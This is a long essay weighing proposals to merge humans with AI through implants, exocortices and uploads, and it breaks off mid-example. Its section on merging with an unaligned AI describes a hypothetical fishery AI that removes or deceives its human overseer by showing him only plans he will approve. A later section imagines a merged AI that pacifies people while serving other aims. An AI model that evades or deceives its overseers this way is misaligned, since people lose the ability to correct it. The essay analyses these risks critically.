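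Better information about a person's values, such as data from a brain implant, would not by itself make an AI pursue those values. A con artist may know exactly what his victim hopes for and use that knowledge to rob her. If engineers already had a method for making an AI pursue the values it had learned, implant data could improve it. Without such a method, the data would mostly give the AI a more detailed picture of the person.

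niplav also considers giving the person a particular job inside the combined system. People with implants would make the long-term plans, and the AI would handle only short-term tasks. This is more specific than most talk of merging, because it identifies which decisions remain human. It could keep the person's aims in control for as long as she did the planning. But the system could then plan only as fast as she could, and a rival without a human planner might overtake it.

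### Whether merging requires an aligned AI first

Shulman also objects to the claim that merging itself aligns the AI. He argues that people would need an aligned AI to merge with in order to produce an aligned merged mind. Once they had that AI, they would no longer need to merge for protection, and the AI could provide the merger later to anyone who still wanted it.

If the AI were not aligned, merging with it could make matters worse. niplav argues that an AI trying to achieve some goal as fully as possible would have reason to remove a human who could interfere. Suppose Tomas has an implant connecting him to an AI that manages a fishery. The AI's goal is to catch as many tonnes as it can this year. Tomas wants there to be fish in ten years, and he can veto the AI's plans. Every veto reduces the catch, so the AI would catch more if it disconnected him or showed him only the plans he was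 likely to approve. A link that can write to the brain would also give the AI, or a hacker, a way to influence him.

niplav's argument assumes that the AI pursues a single goal relentlessly, and not every AI would. An AI with weaker or more mixed motives might put up with Tomas's vetoes. In that case, though, its tolerance would protect the fish, and it might be just as tolerant if Tomas used a keyboard.

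A more hopeful reply is that the AI could get its aims from the person as the two grew together. Strad, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an AI that was part of us would have motives "intrinsically tied to ours", and more strongly than if people had programmed them in. Strad calls much of this speculation and asks whether connecting to a superintelligence would give people full control of it.

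An implant would carry signals between Tomas and the AI, but it would not determine what the AI did with them. If the AI adjusted itself whenever Tomas disapproved of a plan, his aims might gradually shape it. But engineers would have to design that process and make sure the AI learned to pursue his aims, not just to win his approval. Those are ordinary alignment problems, and an implant would not solve them even if it supplied more frequent corrections.

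Shulman's objection is less decisive if alignment comes in degrees. Suppose engineers can build an AI that is mostly aligned but drifts a little as it learns. A person who worked closely with it might notice the drift and correct it, so the merger would be useful even though it could not have created the alignment. This seems to me the best role for an implant, provided the person can recognise drift in a system much cleverer than she is.

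Musk could also say that Shulman overlooks the danger of monopoly. If an AI were perfectly aligned with the aims of a small group, everyone else would still have reason to fear it. Giving everyone an aligned AI of their own would help. People would need access to the AI and some control over who runs it, but they wouldn't need an implant for either. An implant might even create another monopoly, because the company that maintained it would have power over its customers.

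### How much a faster link would buy

niplav's main objection is that merging, as most people describe it, is only faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, examine its internal workings and test how it behaves. An implant might let her do these things sooner, but it would give her no new way of making the AI safe.

Suppose an implant makes a supervisor twice as good at overseeing an AI. Once the AI becomes twice as capable, niplav argues, her advantage is gone. More generally, if an implant multiplies a supervisor's ability by *c* and the AI's capability doubles every *T* months, the AI surpasses her *T* × log₂ *c* months later than it otherwise would. With a doubling time of six months, a twofold improvement delays this by six months, and a thousandfold improvement delays it by only about five years, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings.

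Musk replied to Urban that the interface could increase bandwidth "by orders of magnitude", but bandwidth is not the same as ability. A lawyer who could receive a contract a thousand times faster would still have to think about what it meant, and how quickly a brain can do that is partly an empirical question. The AI might also reason in concepts that had no human equivalent, and translating them would take time however fast the link was.

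A constant gain can still be worth having. niplav accepts that a person with an implant might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and spot an undesirable line of thought before the AI acted on it. Catching a dangerous plan after two seconds instead of two hours could allow people to stop it in time. A few extra years might also be enough for researchers to find a better method of alignment. Musk's defence that the interface is a step in the right direction is reasonably convincing if the aim is to gain time, but he presented it as a way for people to live alongside superintelligence permanently.

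### The comparison with the limbic system

Musk's comparison is appealing because the brain seems to contain a partnership of this kind. The cortex plans better than the limbic system, but people do not usually feel that their ability to reason has taken them over. They use it to get the food, company and comfort that the limbic system makes them want.

niplav calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system is not a cleverer optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own. This is a good reply to Urban's suggestion that the AI would be one more voice in the mind, like hunger. Hunger can make Urban eat a ninth sweet, but it cannot devise a ten-year plan to get more sweets and conceal it from the rest of him. A superintelligence with different aims might do just that.

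In Musk's version, however, the AI takes the place of the cortex and the person's present brain that of the limbic system, so the comparison does include a cleverer partner. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in bodies that survived or died as a whole, and neither can separate from the other. (The division between them is also less clear than Musk suggests, since emotion and reasoning both depend on circuits that run through both.) An AI could have a separate origin, run on separate hardware and continue after the person's death. It would lack the shared history and fate that help explain why the parts of a brain cooperate.

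Even within the brain, the newer planning part does not always serve the older limbic system. Urban reports the neuroscientist Moran Cerf's proposal that a brain interface could give people the experience of eating chocolate cake while their bodies received healthy food. The simulated cake would satisfy the limbic system, but the planning part would determine what they ate. Most people might welcome this arrangement because they identify with the planning part.

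If people merged with a superintelligence in the way Musk describes, they would occupy the position of the limbic system. The AI could give them a steady feeling of success and companionship while using their resources for something else. They might even say "I got it" when the AI solved a problem whose solution didn't benefit them. So a merged mind could feel like a single self and still neglect what its human part wanted.

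### Whether people should need an implant to be safe

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell objects to the idea of merging with AI for protection. He argues that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He would rather have engineers build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. That uncertainty would give a machine a reason to let people correct it or switch it off.

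Russell's objection would apply even if implants worked perfectly. Many people would not want an operation, and some could not safely have one. If safety depended on merging, they would have to accept the surgery or rely on the goodwill of those who had merged. Merge Labs hopes to avoid cutting into the brain, which would make the choice less drastic, but people would still be under pressure to alter their neurons to be safe.

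Defenders of merging reply that humanity may not get to choose the safer course. AI-Curious' *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)* (2024) presents the argument of Trent McConaghy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that people should prepare for a possibly hostile superintelligence by becoming more than human. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* warns that strict enough limits on technology would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion. It predicts that people will accept the risks instead, and that they will need a closer fusion with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world.

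These are reasons to want some protection against an AI that nobody managed to align. But Shulman's objection also matters most in that case, because the only superintelligence available to merge with would be the one people feared.

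## The argument that a superintelligence would gain little from its human part

Some critics make the replacement argument, which holds that the human part of a merged mind would fade away even if people had no reason to fear the superintelligence they merged with. The machine would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the brain contributed too little to be worth keeping. The merged mind could then discard its human part without any hostility toward humans.

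### The steps of the argument

Writers who make the argument seldom set out all of it, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine part of a merged mind keeps growing in speed and capacity, and the biological part does not.
2. Past some point, the human part adds almost nothing to what the whole can do, or slows it down.
3. A system under pressure to perform keeps only the parts that pay for themselves.
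4. So the merged mind drops its human part, or the human part ceases to matter to what the mind does.

The premise about growth has the most support. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists physical limits on the brain, including its number of cells, the energy it can use, the speed of its signals, and how much information it can take in or give out. Artificial systems need not share these limits, since engineers can add processors or build faster ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), Anthony Berglas adds that nobody can copy a brain or physically extend it, that it takes many years to develop, and that its intelligence is lost when it dies. A program can move to a more powerful computer or run across many.

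Berglas asks why a self-optimising AI with no human part would "waste even 1% of the world's resources on man", and points out that evolution has left no other human-like species alive. One could also ask why a merged mind would spend even 1 percent of its own resources on a brain. But Berglas's AI was never a person, and he thinks it would have no need for love because it would have no children to raise. A merged mind would start out with a person's attachments, including her attachment to herself, so unlike his AI, it might have a reason to keep the brain.

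### The shrinking share of the computing

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that de Garis considers merging pointless because a hybrid with so much electronic processing power would hardly differ from a pure machine. His confidence comes from the growth of computer chips. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) wrote that chip performance was doubling every year or so, whereas human brains had taken a million years to double their capacity. A longer text, *The Artilect War*, extends this to forty doublings, which would multiply performance by about a trillion. In a paper with the same title, de Garis expects machines to reach trillions of trillions of times the human level, which would take about 80 doublings. In an interview for Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he said that a grain of sand could out-compute the brain if engineers could store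 a bit on each atom and switch it a trillion times a second.

Suppose the brain and the machine start with equal computing power, and the machine's power doubles every year. After *n* years the human share of the total is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). That is a third after one year, about 0.1 percent after ten years and less than 0.001 percent after seventeen. If each doubling took two years, the share would take thirty-four years to fall that far. Slower progress only postpones the result, unless the growth stops.

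Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of merging, accepts the general point. In his 2001 reply to Hawking, he credited Moravec with observing that a hybrid brain would ultimately be "99.999…% nonbiological". He expected direct connections to keep people level with AI for only a couple more decades, until about the middle of this century. Since he now dates the nanobot link to the 2030s, that would leave ten or twenty years before the connections stopped being enough. This is only a small problem for Kurzweil, because he regards the nonbiological part as an extension of the person, but it is a bigger one for people who want to merge so that their present brains will still matter.

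De Garis's figures suggest that the human part might cease to matter, but they give a merged mind little reason to remove it, because the smaller its share of the computing, the less its removal would save. Someone trying to cut a household budget of £100,000 a year would hardly begin with an item that cost £1, which is the same proportion, 0.001 percent.

### Waiting for the human

A human brain could slow down the rest of a merged mind even if it did almost none of the computing. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. He also wrote that a computer can accurately store billions of facts, while people struggle to remember a handful of phone numbers, and that machines can share knowledge instantly. Berglas writes that neurons fire roughly 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer performs several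 billion operations in the same time.

The brain makes up for much of its neurons' slowness because its 100 billion or so neurons work at once. But extra neurons help less when each thought depends on the one before. If the machine can't continue without the person's answer, it has to wait.

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much such waiting slows a job. If a fraction *f* of the work must run at human speed and the rest runs *s* times faster, the whole job runs 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster than it would if a human did it all. Suppose a job would take a woman 100 hours, but she now does only 1 percent of it and a machine does the rest 1,000 times faster than she could. Her part takes an hour and the machine's takes about six minutes, so the whole job runs about 91 times faster. However fast the machine becomes, the job can never run more than 100 times faster, because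 her part still takes an hour.

The same formula gives these speeds, relative to a human working alone, when the person does less:

| Share of the work done at human speed | Machine 1,000 times faster | Machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | just under 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 9,901 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the slower machine, a rival with no human part would be eleven times faster than a merged mind in which the person did 1 percent of the work. With the faster machine, the rival would be ten thousand times faster. The person does the same work in both cases, but keeping her involved puts the merged mind further behind as the machine improves. Consulting her less often helps only until the machine gets much faster. If she did only 0.01 percent of the work, the merged mind would lose 9 percent of its possible speed with the slower machine,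 but 99 percent with the faster one.

Sotala and Yampolskiy apply Amdahl's law to AI research, where human insight may become the bottleneck as machines take over the rest. They note that halving the human contribution at most doubles the speed, which could give people a false sense of safety. Cutting it from 50 percent to 1 percent could then make progress ninety-nine times faster, by their figure. The law itself gives a gain of at most fifty times, which would still be an abrupt change. People in a merged mind might likewise see only a mild incentive for the machine to leave them out, until it had automated nearly everything else.

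Amdahl's law applies only if the machine has to stop while the person thinks, and often it wouldn't have to. A grandmaster connected to a chess engine could study the position at her own pace while the engine played on. She would hardly slow it down, but the game might be over by the time she had an idea. She could affect the result only if the engine waited for her, or if she worked on a question that didn't need a quick answer. One such question might be what the engine should try to achieve.

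### The cost of staying human

Uploading could remove the bottleneck, since an upload might run as fast as its hardware allowed. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) explains why this might not be enough, although he had proposed uploading as a way to keep up with robots.

He imagines a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become one computer network. Uploads live there alongside AI programs that are at least as clever, and everyone has to earn the memory and computing time they need to live. Some residents convert raw matter into more computer, while others do research, run banks or arrange deals on commission. Those that can't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures.

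An upload would need a lot of computing resources because a human mind needs a body, or at least the illusion of one. Moravec says that people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank, and he concludes that an upload would need simulated senses and surroundings to stay sane. He estimates that less than 10¹⁵ bits could encode a human brain, but that the body and surroundings might need a thousand times as much storage. On those figures, the simulated body and surroundings would take up about 99.9 percent of the upload's memory. An AI of equal intelligence could probably manage with less memory.

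The upload is also clumsy at doing business with other programs. Software first has to show it each program as something a person could recognise, perhaps an animal or a demon, and show account entries as gold coins. The upload's mind then has to convert these images back into abstractions. Moravec compares the upload to a person in a diving suit trudging among dolphins.

To economise, the upload first replaces its simulated body, and the parts of its mind that interpreted the senses, with simpler programs that have roughly the same effect on its consciousness. It still experiences colours, smells and faces, but the programs supply only the details it notices. The AIs continue to outdo it because their thinking suits the work. The upload then buys programs from them to replace some of its innermost mental processes, and becomes a little more like them with each purchase. It ends up as a bodiless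 mind of great clarity and understanding that "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

The upload in cyberspace alters itself voluntarily, as the upload in *After Life* did when it edited its capacity for boredom. But the one in cyberspace has to pay its bills, so it can't stop altering itself when it is satisfied with the result.

Sotala and Yampolskiy use horses as a historical example of workers who could not earn their keep. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. They quote the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observed that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed employed, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Moravec's upload has a similar expense, since it spends its wages on a simulated body.

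Moravec's first round of cuts, which trims the simulation, saves nearly all the storage, yet by his description it leaves the upload's experience much as it was. The mind becomes inhuman only in the second round, when it buys new ways of thinking. These can save little storage, because the brain took up only about a thousandth of the total. The upload buys them to earn more. It could do without them if a mind with human habits of thought and modest expenses could still make a living, and Moravec allows that a few humans might do so by producing human-flavoured art.

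### Why people might not merge by default

In Moravec's account, competition changes uploaded people after they leave their bodies. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most people would merge with machines at all. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he answers the question of whether humans and AIs will merge with "not by default", and says he is more confident in this than in any other prediction in the essay.

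The argument begins with the history of tools. People have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could put a sword or a gun in someone's arm if anyone wanted it. People do accept some implants, such as pacemakers and artificial hearts, which Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, mentions as early examples of enhancement. But these mostly make up for something that has failed, and a healthy person has less reason to implant a tool that works well in her hand.

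Alexander makes a similar point about brain-computer interfaces. He argues that a calculator in the head that adds 7 and 5 when its owner thinks of the sum is not much better than one in the hand. He thinks really merging with AI would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain was still the person's own. If he is right, much of the replacement would happen during the merger, before any competition began.

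Alexander's last reason comes from chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks other fields might go through a similar period, when AI outperforms people but the two together outperform either alone. He expects that period to be over by the time merging is possible. A few eccentric rich people might merge after that, but they would be only slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

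The timing looks plausible, since surgeons are still testing brain implants in small numbers of patients while AI advances quickly. However, chess is a narrow guide to other work, and researchers have tested teams of people and AI systems on many other tasks. The rules of chess define winning, so a human partner can contribute only better moves. Much other work requires someone to decide what a good result would be, and a person might still help with that long after the machine stopped needing technical advice.

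### Brain tissue and human thinking

De Garis's arithmetic concerns the biological part of a hybrid, so Amdahl's law is a problem for people only as long as they think with neurons. A person might give up her neurons and still keep her ways of thinking. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to abandon their biological core entirely, and he presents this kind of uploading as a way to keep up. Whether the person would survive uploading is a further question, but an upload that reasoned as she did and wanted what she wanted would have kept much that was human.

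An upload could also grow in ways that a brain cannot, by editing its own code, trying the effects of simulated drugs, and testing changes on copies that it could restore if something went wrong. But Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, so changes that greatly improved them might be hard to find. They cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues by analogy that it is much easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers while keeping it healthy.

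AI developers have more freedom because they can choose a design that is easy to change. An upload might therefore improve every year and still fall further behind AI. An exocortex might help a person's mind grow while staying recognisably human, as Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest, but its designers would be competing with AI developers who did not have to imitate a brain.

The premise that the human part cannot grow is convincing for tissue but doubtful for uploads. Minds with no obligation to stay human would still probably grow faster, which would put an upload at a disadvantage in Moravec's marketplace without changing what it wanted.

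### Who sets the goals

A component can do very little of a system's work and still determine its purpose. A thermostat uses a tiny fraction of a heating system's energy but controls when the boiler runs. Moravec described a similar arrangement for companies run entirely by robots. Immensely powerful modules would reason and plan, while much simpler ones would shape the whole company's character by defining which outcomes were desirable. He thought people could make such companies much safer by building human rights and other laws into the simpler modules.

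De Garis's conclusion that a hybrid would hardly differ from a pure machine does not follow from the human part's small share of the computing. Two merged minds could both be 99.999 percent machine and still behave very differently if their human parts set their goals. One might spend centuries restoring wetlands while the other tried to corner the market in tin.

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If the thesis is correct, a superintelligence could take its goals from a human, however limited her intelligence. It could also have goals that had nothing to do with her, so her influence would depend on how its designers had connected her to it.

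Even with a good connection, the machine would still have to interpret what its human part wanted. Suppose Amara restores church organs and has merged with a machine that runs her workshops. She can say in one sentence that the instruments should sound as their builders intended. The machine still has to decide which pipes are original, how much wheeze to leave in, and whether to save the carved case or the bellows if there isn't money for both. If it makes 1,000 decisions a second and she can make one every ten seconds, she will settle one decision in 10,000. The machine can either wait for her to make the others, which makes her the bottleneck again, or make them itself, so that its own idea of what she would want governs nearly everything.

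Amara might accept that if the machine's idea were accurate. But the machine could then go on restoring organs in her way with no brain attached, just as a firm can follow a dead founder's wishes. Her aims would survive the loss of her human part, but she might not. Someone would be left to enjoy the music only if the machine were conscious.

If the machine's idea of what Amara wants were inaccurate, she could usefully correct it. She wouldn't need to be fast, because a single correction on a large question, such as whether to sell the workshops, could matter more than millions of small decisions. She would be useful only as long as she knew something about her wishes that the machine had not yet learned. That could be a long time, since people's wishes change, but it would be unwise to rely on it for ever.

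### Keeping a part that does not pay

People keep some things for reasons other than usefulness. A father may read to his daughter at bedtime, even though he reads badly and could play her a recording by a trained actor, and he doesn't regard his own part as an inefficiency. If a merged mind retained the person's aims, one of them would probably be to go on thinking and living roughly as the person had. It would then count the removal of its human part as a loss, even if the rest of it worked better afterwards.

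How far competitive pressure would force a mind to give up such attachments depends partly on who does the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* criticises the claim that competition will favour selfish AI systems. It argues that people use foresight when they choose which systems to keep, and may choose traits they like, such as obedience, even in a ruthless market. The paper accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. A merged mind that chose among its own parts would be closer to the supervised case, because it could apply its own standards, as dog breeders do when they favour flat faces that make it harder for dogs to breathe.

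Moravec's cyberspace also has more spare resources than the fate of his upload suggests. Its residents include artists, whose customers pay them for things that don't obviously produce any memory or computing time, so those customers must have something to spare. Moravec also calculates that if every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million people each, including their simulated bodies and surroundings. Uploads would run short only if they and their competitors multiplied until they filled that space, and whether that happens depends on how selection acts on whole populations.

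Laws could relieve the pressure too. In his 1994 essay, Moravec expects human voters to tax the robot companies and live on the proceeds in a long, comfortable retirement. Anyone who wants to grow beyond broad human limits has to renounce her legal standing as a human, give up this income and leave Earth with a severance payment. If she fails to keep up with her neighbours in space, they are likely to eat her and reorganise her useful thoughts to serve their own goals. These rules would protect people who stayed human from the competition, but not people who merged. A different government could support merged minds that had kept their human parts.

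Moravec nevertheless expects the emigrants to keep some of their human character. He suggests that they might divide their minds into a detailed design that they change often and a "constitution" of basic principles that they rarely change. He thinks most former humans would stay decent, partly because everyone in a society of immortals would remember who had cheated. The usefulness of a good reputation would protect honest dealing but not human thought, since a mind could keep its promises and otherwise be nothing like a human one. But Moravec also asks why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. His question points to a more durable reason to stay decent, which is that a decent person doesn't want to lose her decency even if she could gain by it.

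The replacement argument is strong against the view that a superintelligence would keep human thinking because it is useful. A machine that can do the same work better and faster does not need human thinking, just as farmers with tractors did not need plough horses. The argument is much weaker against the view that a merged mind would keep its human part because it values that part. People still keep horses, mostly because they enjoy riding and are fond of the animals.

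Fondness can change, however, and a mind able to rewrite itself could change it deliberately. An upload that had already edited its capacity for boredom might find its attachment to its old self just as inconvenient. Moravec's constitution could protect that attachment if the upload had included it before having any reason to remove it.

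## The case for enlarging minds in ways that keep them human-like

Sotala and Yampolskiy think that whether a hybrid keeps its human values depends more on the kind of machinery attached to the brain than on the machinery's processing power, which was the only measure De Garis used. Programs that work very differently from a brain could substantially change how the brain itself works, but an extension built like the brain might leave a person's values intact.

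### An extension that learns with the brain

The extension they have in mind is Sotala and Valpola's exocortex, which would start out nearly empty and learn as the cortex does. A region of cortex learns by finding patterns in whatever input reaches it. In people blind since early childhood, for example, the visual cortex helps with reading braille. An exocortex that learned the same way should find patterns in the brain's activity, while the brain found patterns in the exocortex's.

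Suppose Nadia, a cellist, has such a device. When she practises a suite, the exocortex receives signals from her hearing, her fingers and her memory of her teacher's corrections. It begins to predict what her natural cortex will do next, and the cortex comes to rely on these predictions. Areas of the cortex already pass what they have learned to one another, and Sotala and Valpola expect the same to happen across the artificial link. After some years, the cortex and the exocortex each hold part of her knowledge of the suite. If some of her natural tissue then dies, the exocortex already does part of that tissue's work and can learn more from the tissue that remains, much as healthy areas of the brain take over some functions after a stroke.

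Nobody has to identify Nadia's values and write them into the device. It starts with no aims, and it learns about the cello from the brain of someone who already loves it. The brain regions outside her cortex, which help produce fear, hunger and pleasure, stay in place and still affect what she finds worth doing. The AI that ran Tomas's fishery, by contrast, had its own goal before anyone connected him to it.

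Brain-like architecture alone would give Nadia's values limited protection, since torturers' brains have the same architecture. A new exocortex could become part of a miser's mind as easily as part of hers, so her values would depend on the years it spent learning with her. If she skipped those years by buying a device already trained on other people's skills, she would lose much of that protection. The parts of her brain outside the cortex would still age. No one knows what a person with ten times the usual amount of cortex would care about.

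### Linked minds

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and in some tests afterwards each half seems unaware of what the other has seen. Sotala and Valpola imagine the reverse, connecting the brains of two or more people, perhaps through their exocortices, and call the result mind coalescence.

A link of this kind might only improve communication, but the process that moves Nadia's memories into her exocortex could also exchange memories between her and anyone connected to it. Suppose she links with the other three members of her string quartet, and they play better than ever. After a year, she also remembers the violist's childhood in Lyon and misses his grandmother.

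In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala expects that large groups could join into a single entity that would do everything much better than a traditional human. If its members also copied one another's memories, he writes, "there would be no persons". In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy also suggest that most humans might stop being distinct people in any real sense, but leave readers to decide whether this would be bad.

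With an exocortex, Nadia's mind could therefore stay human-like but stop being hers. Her aims would be one influence among four, or among four thousand. The group's members would probably treat one another well, since each would feel the others' pain, but people outside the group would not have that protection. Nadia could link only during rehearsals or keep some memories private. Whether she could hold back without falling behind would depend partly on how much competition she faced from groups that shared everything.

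### Warwick's cyborg values

The engineer Kevin Warwick thinks people could lose their regard for others without going nearly so far. In *Homo Technologicus*, Warwick (2016) worries about direct links between a computer and the nervous system that take people well beyond normal human performance, but not about glasses, phones, pacemakers or brain implants that treat disease. He argues that such people's thoughts would have a different foundation, and that their values "would relate to their own life", in which ordinary humans might not matter very much.

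Warwick has tried some modest enhancements himself. In 1998 a doctor put a transmitter in his left arm that opened doors and switched on lights in his building, and he soon regarded it as part of himself. In 2002 surgeons placed an array of electrodes in a nerve in his arm. The array let him sense objects by ultrasound, exchange signals with his wife's nervous system, and control a robotic hand across the Atlantic while feeling the force of its grip. He also points out that a change of software could repurpose some treatments. For example, a brain stimulator that relieves depression could be programmed to produce good feelings in some circumstances and bad ones in others.

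None of the trials Warwick lists measured whether his values changed, but Sotala and Yampolskiy cite him for the possibility that even fairly small differences from an ordinary brain could lead to "cyborg values". His *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003) warns that cyborgs might act against the interests of humanity. In The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet*, he asks, "why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" His 2016 paper compares an ordinary person who objects to the cyborgs' plans to a cow that walks into a room and moos. Instead of doing what the cow wanted, the people there would remove her, and someone would soon kill her.

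The comparison with cows is vivid but weak. The first cyborgs would have unenhanced parents and old friends, whereas people have no such ties to cows. A large gap in ability also doesn't rule out care, since many adults arrange their whole lives around a toddler.

Warwick makes a better point about communication. He complains that speech turns complex thoughts and feelings into "trivial coded mechanical pressure waves", and he expects cyborgs to communicate by thought alone. They might then find conversation with everyone else slow and limited, and spend most of their time with one another. Rich people who live only among the rich can lose touch with how others live, even with unaltered brains. An exocortex would not prevent this, so Nadia could remain entirely human-like and still neglect people who haven't merged.

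### Uploads as a safety measure

Some researchers would rather copy a human mind than extend one. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this to how someone who knows nothing about architecture may do better to copy a sturdy house than to design a new one. Nobody knows how to write down human values completely, but a faithful upload would already have them. An AI might learn what people want by working out an upload's goals directly from its brain, while the upload corrected the AI's mistakes.

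They also suggest uploading a trusted research team and running it much faster than everyone else. Twelve researchers running at a hundred times human speed would do 1,200 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. They could spend that time on alignment, and if nobody else had fast uploads yet, they would have less reason to trade safety for speed. Salamon presents a similar hope in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which describes joint work with Carl Shulman. Shulman doubts that enhancement could keep people competitive with AI for long. He and Salamon think emulation may help people build safe AI, but they don't consider it "a stable resting point".

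A team could also take over from governments if it thought a hundred times faster than they did. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that its members would have to be extremely reliable and trustworthy. That is hard to check beforehand, because nobody has ever held that kind of power. The computers would also need guarding, because anyone who seized them could replace an upload with a copy of a loyal follower, perhaps without the rest of the world noticing.

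*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that the team would be much slower, and expects a limit of about five times human speed. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can start the next. At ten times human speed, each step would have to take 10 microseconds, but the memo estimates that the neuron calculations alone would take about 11. At five times human speed, the twelve researchers would do 60 researcher-years of work in a year. This would cost about $4.2 billion at the memo's central estimate of $40,000 an hour for each upload.

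That price might still be worth paying if the work prevented a catastrophe, but only if it specifically needed a human, because the memo argues that AI systems will probably do almost any such research far more cheaply. The memo also argues that uploads might not be especially trustworthy. Common drugs and small genetic differences alter people's moods and how they learn, so slight errors in an upload's rules for learning could have similar effects. The upload might be recognisable as the chosen researcher but "effectively drunk or insane". Raising its intelligence would be a far larger change than any drug makes, with effects that would probably be harder to interpret.

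The memo is less convincing when it argues that people can see more of what happens inside AI systems than inside uploads, and will have tested the AI systems more thoroughly. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research acknowledges that scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, AI systems have. Researchers could also record an upload's activity in as much detail as they liked, and they have lifelong experience of judging other people. The memo is more convincing about studying values, because AI systems trained on human writing already contain a rich model of what people care about, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains to scan them.

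An emulation might also arrive too late. According to the memo, uploads could affect the outcome mainly if governments halted AI development while researchers finished the work on emulation. The memo puts the chance that uploads would be useful in principle at 10 percent and, if they would be, the chance that such a halt would be politically possible at 10 percent, which makes 1 percent for both. These are rough guesses, but someone who put each chance at 30 percent would still get only 9 percent.

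Trying and failing to upload anyone could leave people worse off. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving 5 to 95 percent of the problems would be bad, because AI developers could use what researchers had learned about how brains work. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes AI loosely based on the brain from both emulation and AI built from scratch. This loosely brain-based AI might have human-like abilities without any particular person's values, and an unfinished emulation project could help build it. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less worried, since they think uploading research need not speed up AI very much.

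### Koene's case for uploads over designed AI

Koene (2011) argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that natural selection operates at every scale, so a thinking being will need a reward system that favours its survival if it is to last. He adds that some beings will learn to modify their own rewards, and he sees evidence that humans have already begun.

Koene does not believe that anyone can design an AI that stays friendly. A generally intelligent AI has to learn and adapt, and he considers it a contradiction to expect it to keep one unchangeable goal. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect the worldwide cooperation needed to build a friendly AI. People are about as intelligent as one another, which keeps any one of them from dominating the rest. Koene wants to preserve that balance by uploading people, who could then take part in whatever came next instead of depending on an AI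 staying friendly.

If a mind that learns cannot keep a fixed goal, an upload cannot keep one either. Koene seems aware of this, since he warns that minds without a fixed purpose can fall into nihilism. His proposal would let people join the competition without ensuring that they still wanted what they want now. The premise that a learning mind cannot keep a fixed goal is also too strong. Many parents keep learning all their lives and never stop loving their children, because what they learn changes how they look after them without changing their wish to do so.

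The balance might not last among uploads, because an upload with enough money could run a thousand copies of itself, while even the richest person today has only one brain. Its neighbours would then have reason to worry about whether it wished them well.

### A way to gain time

In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy judged uploading the most promising way to enhance human abilities in response to AI risk. Researchers could alter any part of an uploaded brain without surgery and move the whole mind to better hardware. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected AI systems to eventually outperform uploads at everything, but thought uploads might reduce the AI systems' initial lead and help control unsafe ones until researchers could build safe ones. In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is similarly lukewarm, rating work on the problem "sometimes recommended", below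 its top priorities.

The difficulty of modifying a human brain is one reason for caution, but it might also help keep an upload human-like. Unfortunately, some changes are probably much easier than others. Doctors already have drugs that lift mood or dull anxiety, but none that turn an average physicist into a great one. So an upload might learn to adjust its feelings long before it could make itself much smarter.

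### Drift through small edits

Sotala describes how such adjustments could go wrong. Most people dislike the idea of rewiring their brains for permanent bliss. But someone might have a bad day and edit herself to feel a little better all the time. Once she is happier, permanent bliss seems less objectionable, so she edits herself a little more. Sotala helped devise the exocortex, but he expects attempts to preserve human nature to fail.

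The same thing could happen to someone who never wanted bliss. Suppose Henrik, a doctor, is uploaded at fifty. His mother has dementia and lives in a care home, and he phones her every evening. The calls upset him so much that he makes mistakes at work. Before the upload he would have taken a pill for his distress, but now he reduces it directly, by a fifth.

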